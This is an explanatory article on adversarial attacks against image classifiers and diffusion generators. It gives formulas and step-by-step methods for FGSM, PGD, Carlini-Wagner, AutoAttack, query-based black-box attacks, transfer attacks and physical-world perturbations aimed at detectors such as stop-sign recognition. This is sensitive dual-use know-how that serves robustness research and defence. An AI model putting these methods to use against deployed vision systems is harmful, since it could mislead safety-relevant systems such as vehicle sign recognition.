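# Adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision, and how far they carry over to diffusion image generators

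## Classifiers, diffusion generators and the terms of an attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail, and how the builders of those systems can prevent it. In computer vision, it centres on the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually too slightly for a person to mind, so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which give an image one label from a fixed list. A newer and smaller literature deals with diffusion models, which produce whole images, usually from a written description. Both are neural networks and share much of the same mathematics, but they differ in what counts as a failure and, often, in who wants to cause it.

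Research on adversarial attacks began with junk e-mail. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed that a learning program could work out which words to add to a message to get it past a spam filter, and Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed the same trick against simple linear filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that more complicated models, which many researchers had hoped would resist, were vulnerable to attacks that followed the model's own gradient, the slope that shows which change to an input moves the output fastest. At the end of that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in deep networks, which had just become the leading method for image recognition, and gave adversarial examples their name. Attacks on diffusion models followed in 2023 with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Glaze, which perturb a picture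 so that a generator mishandles it. Their makers offered them as protection for people whose pictures a generator might copy or alter.

### A classifier and its gradient

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns k scores, one for each possible label ("robin", "panda" and so on). A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction.

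Training sets the network's weights, which are its internal numbers. For each training image, a program computes a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this a very large number of times with more images.

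The same calculus can be applied to the image. Suppose a toy classifier takes two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and outputs "cat" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The score here is 0.7, so the output is "cat". The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is (0.5, 0.4), the pixel values, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is (3, −2), the weights. Anyone who can compute the pixel gradient knows that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will reduce the score. A shift of 0.15 in each brings it to −0.05 and changes the output to "dog". A real photograph has a hundred thousand values to shift instead of two, so a much smaller change to each can be enough.

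Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest change r to an image x that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label l to x + r, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a standard gradient-based optimiser. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised the original pictures correctly but labelled the altered ones "ostrich". The typical change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

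Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which left them hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. It got none right after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Adversarial changes can also transfer, which means they cause errors in networks other than the one the attacker used to compute them, called the surrogate model. Adversarial digits computed on one small network made a network of a different size err 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused no errors.

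### From noise to picture

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a version that is still the usual starting point for explaining the rest. Its forward process involves no learning. A training image x₀ receives a little Gaussian noise at each of T = 1,000 steps: step t shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance β_t, which rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, nobody has to run the steps one at a time. Write α_t for 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of all the α's up to step t. The noisy image at step t is then

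$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

where n is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. (Most papers write this noise as ε, which is also the usual letter for the size limit of an attack.) Under this schedule the weight on the picture, √ᾱ_t, falls to about 0.28 at step 500 and to about 0.006 at step 1,000, by which point almost nothing of the picture remains.

Learning comes in with the denoiser, a network that estimates n from the noisy image. A training round picks an image, a random step t and a random n, mixes them by the formula above and feeds the result to the denoiser. The loss is the squared error of its estimate n̂:

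$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,n}\,\big\| n - \hat n_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

Training uses the gradient of this loss to adjust the denoiser's weights θ, as it does for a classifier. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, because the forward formula converts one into the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two as mathematically equivalent.

To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise x_T and works backwards from t = T to t = 1:

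$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - w_t\,\hat n_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Each step subtracts a small portion w_t of the estimated noise, about a hundredth of it at step 500. Every step except the last then adds new random noise z, whose size σ_t the designer fixes in advance, so the result depends on this added noise as well as the random starting noise. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes a faster sampler that skips steps. Its usual update rule adds no new noise, so only the starting noise is random.

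So far the model produces whatever resembles its training data. To make it follow a text, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, passed the caption through a text encoder and fed the result into the denoiser's layers by cross-attention, a mechanism through which each region of the image can draw on the words relevant to it. The estimate becomes n̂(x_t, t, y), with y for the caption. Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the caption, using a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the condition at random, so that one network learned to work both with and without it. For text, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, an empty string can stand in for the missing caption. In sampling, the program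 computes both estimates and pushes from the unconditional one towards, and past, the conditional one:

$$\tilde n = \hat n(x_t,t) + s\,\big[\hat n(x_t,t,y) - \hat n(x_t,t)\big], \qquad s \ge 1$$

At s = 1 this is the ordinary conditional estimate. Larger values give pictures that fit the condition better and vary less.

People also use diffusion models on existing pictures, which is when perturbing a picture becomes worthwhile. The simplest way to edit is to run the forward process part of the way and then denoise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) did this in *SDEdit* with rough paintings and pasted-together photographs. The noise wiped out the crude detail but left the layout, and the denoiser filled in plausible detail. On a time scale from 0 (the input itself) to 1 (pure noise), starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for them. Starting closer to 1 gave more realistic images that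 were less faithful to the input.

The other common use is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a few new pictures. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) took three to five photographs of a subject, such as one particular dog, captioned them all "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters, and continued training with the usual loss. After about 1,000 training steps, which took five minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor for Stable Diffusion, the model could generate pictures of that dog on a beach or in a bucket on request. This training alone makes the model slowly forget what other dogs look like, so Ruiz and colleagues had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures for the caption "a dog" and added a second loss term that trained the new model on those pictures too. Textual inversion, a lighter method from the same year, leaves the weights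 unchanged and learns only an internal representation for a new word. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion, people found DreamBooth's pictures truer to the subject in 68% of cases and textual inversion's in 22%.

### Pixel-space and latent models

Ho and colleagues used a pixel-space model, which adds and removes noise directly on the pixels. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest such models of their day took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single V100 processor, much of it used for detail that no viewer would notice. They proposed the latent diffusion model instead, in which an encoder E first compresses the image x into a smaller array z = E(x), called the latent, and a decoder D turns latents back into images. Both are trained beforehand and then kept fixed. The noising, loss and sampling are the same as above, with z in place of x. If the encoder shrinks each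 side by a factor f = 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, which is a sixty-fourth of the number of pixels.

In a latent diffusion model, a perturbation of the pixels has to pass through the encoder before it can affect the denoiser. An attacker can therefore target either network, and the encoder is much easier to attack. Pixel-space models do not have this encoder.

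Most current generators are still latent. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call latent diffusion the de facto paradigm for large text-to-image systems and cite the Seedream and FLUX families as examples. When they trained the same architecture on the same data both ways, the pixel-space version learned more slowly and had not caught up when the computing budget ran out. But they also converted two finished latent models, Z-Image and FLUX2-klein, to work on pixels, and report comparable quality at three to nearly five times the speed. Other generators are built for pixels from the start, such as the one presented in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which comes in two sizes, 8 billion and more than 200 billion parameters. Results that depend on the encoder therefore apply to most current generators, but may apply to fewer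 in the future.

### Goal, access, budget and moment

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write an attack on any vision model F in a general form. Find the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathcal{D}\big(F(x),\,F(x+\delta)\big)$$

where 𝒟 measures how far the output has moved and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Szegedy and colleagues had fixed the outcome and looked for the smallest change. Here the size is fixed and the attacker looks for the most damage, which makes it easier to compare models, since all of them face the same budget. The share of test images that a classifier gets right without an attack is its clean accuracy, and the share it gets right under a stated attack and budget is its robust accuracy. The latter figure means little without the attack and the budget beside it.

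A budget limits the size of a perturbation, which can be measured by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single value changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a perturbation changes the values of a four-value image by 3/255, −4/255, 0 and 0, its ℓ∞ norm is 4/255 and its ℓ2 norm is 5/255, because 3² + 4² = 5². On full-sized images, the two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255, about 0.016, and an ℓ2 norm of 6.1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms, so it is the larger change by ℓ∞ but the smaller by ℓ2. Neither norm measures what people notice, but both are easy to compute and to prove things about. Guo and colleagues show that a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can make a classifier mislabel a photograph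 it had labelled "robin" with 98.23% confidence, even though the two pictures look the same.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack has the harder task of causing the specific output the attacker chose.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker can see of the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and can either compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, or send the target many queries and learn from the replies. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of attacks on large models, also separates targets that return probabilities from those that return only the top labels, which give the attacker less information. Diffusion models are unusually exposed to white-box attacks because, as Truong and colleagues point out,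 their developers have published many of them for anyone to download. It is therefore easy to get white-box access to some generator, but harder to know which generator somebody else will use.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data from which a model learns. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. With generators, the same perturbed photograph can act as either kind of attack. The perturbation works as evasion if someone feeds the photograph to an editing tool, and as poisoning if they fine-tune a model on it. In the second case, it has to survive a thousand training steps to have any effect.

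### What changes when the output is a picture

A classifier has one right answer per image, so an attack on it either works or fails, and the success rate is easy to measure. A generator can produce many acceptable pictures for a prompt such as "a dog on a beach", and the same holds for most edits. The attacker therefore has to choose the measure 𝒟, and that choice can determine whether the attack counts as a success. For example, an editing tool might produce quite different pictures from a clean photograph and its perturbed copy. The attack has succeeded if 𝒟 is the distance between outputs, yet the second picture may be just as good an edit.

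Researchers often resort to comparing whole sets of images, most commonly with FID, which uses a network's features to measure the distance between two sets. A lower score means the sets are more alike. FID can't be used to assess a single image, and it depends on the reference set. The same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. The features also come from a classifier, and classifiers can be fooled. Ho and Salimans noted that an earlier guidance method, which steered sampling with a classifier's gradient, could be read as an adversarial attack on an image classifier, and they asked whether this explained its good scores. Their own method reached a similar trade-off between quality and variety without a classifier gradient, which is evidence against that explanation. It doesn't show that FID is reliable for images that someone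 has perturbed on purpose.

Randomness also makes generators harder to attack. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, so an attacker can check the result before using it. A generator draws new noise on each run, so a perturbation is useful only if it works for most draws. The noise is also large. Ho and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, which turns a budget of 8/255 into 16/255, or about 0.06. By step 500, the forward formula has shrunk that to less than 0.02, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96, more than fifty times as large. A perturbation can still have an effect because, unlike the noise, it pushes many pixels in a coordinated way, but it is at a much greater disadvantage than in a classifier.

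The roles of attacker and defender can also be reversed. In the classic setting, an outsider perturbs an image to defeat someone else's model, and the model's owner defends it. With generators, the person who adds the perturbation is often the artist who made the picture or the person it shows, trying to keep a model from imitating or altering it. In the technical sense, the artist is then the attacker, and whoever cleans the picture so that the model works again is the defender. Guo and colleagues survey adversarial techniques both as threats and as defences. The attacker now also moves first: attackers of a classifier respond to a model its owner has released, whereas an artist releases a perturbed picture, cannot recall the copies, and has to hope that the perturbation holds against every later model and cleaning method.

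## How adversarial images are computed against classifiers

### One gradient step

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute an adversarial image from a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arrived at the method by way of a very simple classifier, whose score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a perturbation η gives

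$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta$$

and the attacker controls only the last term. If no value may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that η = ε sign(w). All the contributions then push the same way, and the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m the average size of a weight.

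A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 4/255, each value contributes only 0.000016 to the change in the score, but together they shift it by about 2.36. In a softmax, that shift multiplies the label's odds against any rival by more than ten. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most contributions would cancel out, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) would be about 0.006. This is because a sum of random signs grows with the square root of n, while an aligned sum grows with n.

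A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given image its loss behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Putting the gradient in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here L is the training loss and y is the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and a copy perturbed with a budget of 0.007 "gibbon" with 99.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget, 0.25, on handwritten digits, which stay readable because nearly every pixel is either black or white. One of their networks got 89.4% of the perturbed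 digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM gains little from a larger budget. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The gradient is computed at the starting image, so it may be a poor guide for a long step in a fixed direction.

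### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient again after each one. The standard form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for testing defences. It runs as follows:

1. The attack starts at a random point x⁰ within the budget around the original image x.
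2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current point and moves every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. It projects the result back, which means replacing it with the nearest image that respects the budget.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and may start over from other random points and keep the best result.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

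$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each value to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and a second clip keeps it between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at x_i and rises at each step reaches the upper limit after four steps and stays there unless its gradient changes sign. Under the ℓ2 norm, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

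The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so PGD may not find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The endpoints lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted box, yet their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does, and that a network which withstands PGD will withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. The conjecture does not cover attacks that don't rely on gradients, which matters when a defence makes the gradient itself uninformative (gradient masking).

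### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes it, minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)$$

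where Z_i is the network's score for label i before the softmax. The function f measures how far the chosen label trails its strongest rival. If "panda" scores 9 and "gibbon", the chosen label, scores 6, f is 3. It falls to zero once "gibbon" draws level, and from then on the optimiser gains only by moving the image back towards the original. The constant c sets the balance. If c is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the change is bigger than it has to be, so the attack tries several values and keeps the smallest change that succeeded.

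Carlini and Wagner use f where Szegedy and colleagues had used the ordinary training loss. This substitution defeated defensive distillation, a leading defence of the time, which trains a second network on softened probabilities from a first one. Early tests suggested that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes this success to the use of raw scores instead of softmax probabilities.

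The attack also has versions that measure the size of the change differently. To change as few pixels as possible, it runs the ℓ2 version repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until changing the remaining pixels no longer fools the classifier. For the ℓ∞ norm, it gradually lowers a ceiling on the change to any pixel until it finds no solution. In one extreme case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel the image.

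The distillation episode also shows how to interpret any robustness test based on an attack. If an attack leaves 60% of the answers correct, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. A weak attack gives a valid upper bound, but one too loose to be useful.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) to make weak tests less likely. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which removes the need to tune them and the risk of tuning them badly. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no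 gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another breaks images 21 to 60. Either attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 60%, but the two together show that it is at most 40%. Combining attacks helps when they fail on different images, which is why Croce and Hein chose dissimilar methods instead of four strong variants of PGD.

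AutoAttack takes a lot of computing time. In Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, one run on 1,000 images took 5.4 hours for a single large classifier on an Nvidia H100 processor. Many researchers use plain PGD for routine measurements, and the results can be close to AutoAttack's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that 40 steps of PGD on a Carlini–Wagner loss give accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. That holds for networks trained to resist attacks, whose gradients are informative. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that Square Attack can break defences that mask their gradients, and a test with PGD alone could miss those cases.

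### Attacks without gradients

Black-box attacks differ in how many queries to the target model they need. A transfer attack is computed on a surrogate model and requires no queries to prepare, so the target's owner sees nothing before the attack itself. But the attacker also doesn't learn whether it works until then.

A score-based attack queries the target and uses the probabilities it returns. In principle, an attacker can estimate the gradient from these by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the probability changes. For a photograph of 150,528 values, this takes 150,529 queries for one gradient and about 1.5 million for ten steps of PGD. Practical attacks use far fewer. *Prior Convictions*, which *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* summarises, exploits the fact that the gradient changes little from one step to the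 next and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss goes up, which takes one query per attempt and requires no gradient estimate. Against undefended ImageNet classifiers, practical score-based attacks typically need hundreds or a few thousand queries per image.

A decision-based attack uses only the label that the classifier returns. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else, and searches along the line between the two for the point where the label flips. Halving the interval ten times locates this point to within a thousandth of the distance. The attack then adds small random perturbations around the point, records which ones change the label, and averages them accordingly to estimate the direction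 of the boundary. It takes a step in that direction, searches along the line from the new point to the original, and repeats, getting closer to the original each time. The estimates use the most queries, since each query returns only a yes or no. An attack usually takes thousands of queries per image, or tens of thousands if the change has to be very small.

### How well published transfer attacks hold up

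Many published papers report improvements in transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The targets were seven other standard classifiers, four of them transformers, plus five defended systems. The success rate is the share of perturbed images that a model misclassifies, and the average in the last column includes the surrogate.

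| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 30.3% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7% | 52.9% | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 100.0% | 64.6% | 15.1% | 39.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

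I-FGSM is PGD without the random start. It almost always fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, but does worse than a single step everywhere else in the table because it fits its perturbation to peculiarities of that model. MI-FGSM counters this by carrying over part of the earlier gradients as momentum, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients at nearby points. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM are newer but do worse than VMI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in other families of attack and blame unfair comparisons that left out the strongest older methods.

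But there has been real progress. MEF looks for perturbations where the loss stays high in every direction nearby, so that a somewhat different network is likely to misclassify the image too. OPS computes its gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Using a convolutional surrogate, it fools a vision transformer (ViT) nine times out of ten. It is hard to tell how much of this progress comes from better ideas and how much from more computation, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step. Wang, Ge and colleagues themselves ask researchers to report the computation used in future work.

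Their figures don't always support their advice, either. They recommend adjusting the weight given to each surrogate over plain averaging, but plain averaging over four convolutional networks scored 66.8%, and the four more elaborate weighting schemes they cite scored between 59.7% and 67.1%.

Targeted transfer is still much harder. With 300 steps, the best method, originally designed for untargeted attacks, averaged 56.6%. In the untargeted test, every gradient-based method scored between 39.7% and 49.7% against an adversarially trained classifier, which has learned from perturbed images. Much of that is probably the classifier's ordinary error rate, since the measure also counts images it would get wrong without an attack.

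Adversarially trained classifiers are more vulnerable to adversarial images computed on other adversarially trained classifiers than to those computed on standard ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with their standard versions, using eight small surrogates, sixteen larger targets and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets classified 48.09% of the images correctly when the surrogate was a standard network, but only 13.16% when it was also adversarially trained. For standard targets, the same change lowered accuracy from 32.88% to 26.58%. Publishing an adversarially trained model can therefore help an attacker fool other adversarially trained models.

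### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the linear calculation explained the whole phenomenon. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, so many small aligned changes can add up as they do in the worked example. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved images along the FGSM direction, they found one long continuous stretch of wrong answers. This counted against the earlier suspicion of Szegedy and colleagues that highly nonlinear networks leave rare pockets of error scattered through the space of images, which an attacker would have to hit precisely. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing against FGSM, which also fits the linear explanation, since random noise has no consistent alignment with any gradient.

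Two easy defences also failed. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits. A classifier built on a generative model, which has to learn what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, misclassified 97.5%.

The linear account also suggests why adversarial images transfer between networks. If networks trained on similar data learn similar weights, one perturbation will align with all of them. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, chose the same wrong label in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

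Later results limit how much linearity can explain. If the loss were truly linear within the budget, one step would work as well as ten, but in the benchmark above a single step fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time and ten steps 99.6%. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists further objections: some specially trained linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial images, and one study of ImageNet networks found that their weights are not similar, although perturbations transfer between them.

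High dimension can't fully explain these attacks either. In the calculation, the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, but the ordinary score w·x is a sum over the same pixels and may grow as well. An attack's success depends on how close the images lie to the boundary between labels, relative to the shift. According to one geometric proposal in Zhang and colleagues' survey, natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the network learns very little from training data about directions that lead off the sheet. The boundary can then tilt until it runs close to the data in those directions, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. To explain why attacks transfer between models, the survey cites an estimate that the adversarial directions on handwritten digits form a space of about 25 dimensions, large enough for those of different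 models to overlap.

Neither account explains why a network should give weight to such directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the directions carry real information about the label, in patterns that people don't notice or use. To test this, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, perturbed each one until a standard network gave it some other label, and replaced the correct label with that one. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat" and a faint perturbation towards "cat", so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained from scratch on this set got about 63% right on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The network can hardly have learned this from the visible objects, so the perturbations must have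 contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

One objection was that when the new labels are random, traces of visible features may still leak through the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version in which every class received the label of the next one, so that the visible content consistently suggested a wrong label. Accuracy fell to about 44%, still far above chance. A second objection, from Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), has held up better. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them in the same way learned nothing useful about real images. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either predictive patterns or accidents of a single model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the predictive patterns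 were much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, including diffusion models, than to networks trained on labels.

Awad and colleagues recently found that adversarially trained networks are better surrogates than standard ones. If hidden patterns shared by standard networks were the main reason for transfer, one would expect the opposite, because adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile patterns. They suggest that adversarially trained networks share robust features, and that perturbations aimed at those features work on many models. This evidence is indirect and doesn't refute the experiment with the mislabelled images, but it means that hidden patterns aren't the only reason perturbations transfer, at least at a budget as large as 16/255.

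Wang, Luo and colleagues compared the edges in a picture with the edges in the gradient for 38 models, including some that combine vision and language. The closer the match, the more robust a model tended to be under PGD or AutoAttack. Ranking the models by this match gave the same order as ranking them by attack for about 84% of pairs, and scrambling the positions of the gradient values made the agreement much worse. Less robust models therefore tend to be sensitive to scattered detail that doesn't follow the objects in the picture, as one would expect if they rely on patterns people don't use. The result is a correlation, and the researchers say there is still no general theory connecting the edge match to robustness.

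Attacks that fool a robust model sometimes change what the picture looks like to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best model, at a budget of 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of the attack's images no longer look like their original class. The benchmark counts the network's answer on such an image as an error, even though a person might give the same answer.

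## Patches and attacks in the physical world

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set the exact pixel values a classifier receives. But someone who wants to fool a car's sign recognition can only change the sign. The pixels the car's camera records also depend on the printer, the light and the camera's changing position, which together often make small perturbations ineffective.

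### Why small perturbations get lost

Some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed under easy conditions. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the photographs to Inception v3, the classifier they had used to compute the images. A large fraction still fooled it, although the images had not been specially prepared for printing and photographing. But the phone was pointed almost straight at the page in normal indoor light, and a program used markers in the corners to warp each photographed image back to its original shape and size.

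Distance makes physical attacks much harder. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, attacked YOLO, a detector, which outputs a box, a label and a confidence for each object it finds in an image. They perturbed 100 cropped pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the signs perturbed with an iterative attack and 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the perturbed signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference. This is a weak test, because YOLO missed most of the clean signs at that distance too. However, the share of successful digital attacks that failed in the photographs also rose, from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

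Averaging explains much of the effect that a printed perturbation loses with distance. Suppose its pixels alternate between +8 and −8 brightness levels, like a chessboard, and each camera pixel covers one printed pixel at close range. At three times that distance, each camera pixel covers nine printed pixels, five of one sign and four of the other, and the average change is less than one level. Coarse patterns cancel less. Lu and colleagues' attacks on a traffic-sign classifier produced coarser patterns, and one worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. A perturbation may therefore work only in a narrow range of distances, which a car passes through quickly.

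### Expectation over transformation

The remedy appeared in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the viewing conditions in the optimisation, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as random rotations, distances and changes of brightness, and looks for the image x′ that does best on average:

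$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y\mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, d is a distance between colours that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets how strongly the attack avoids visible changes. For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes the loss on the correct label, and the attacker maximises its average. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so each step of the attack applies a fresh sample of transformations to the current image and averages the gradients.

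The same formula works for solid objects if x is the object's surface texture and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the texture is easy to compute.

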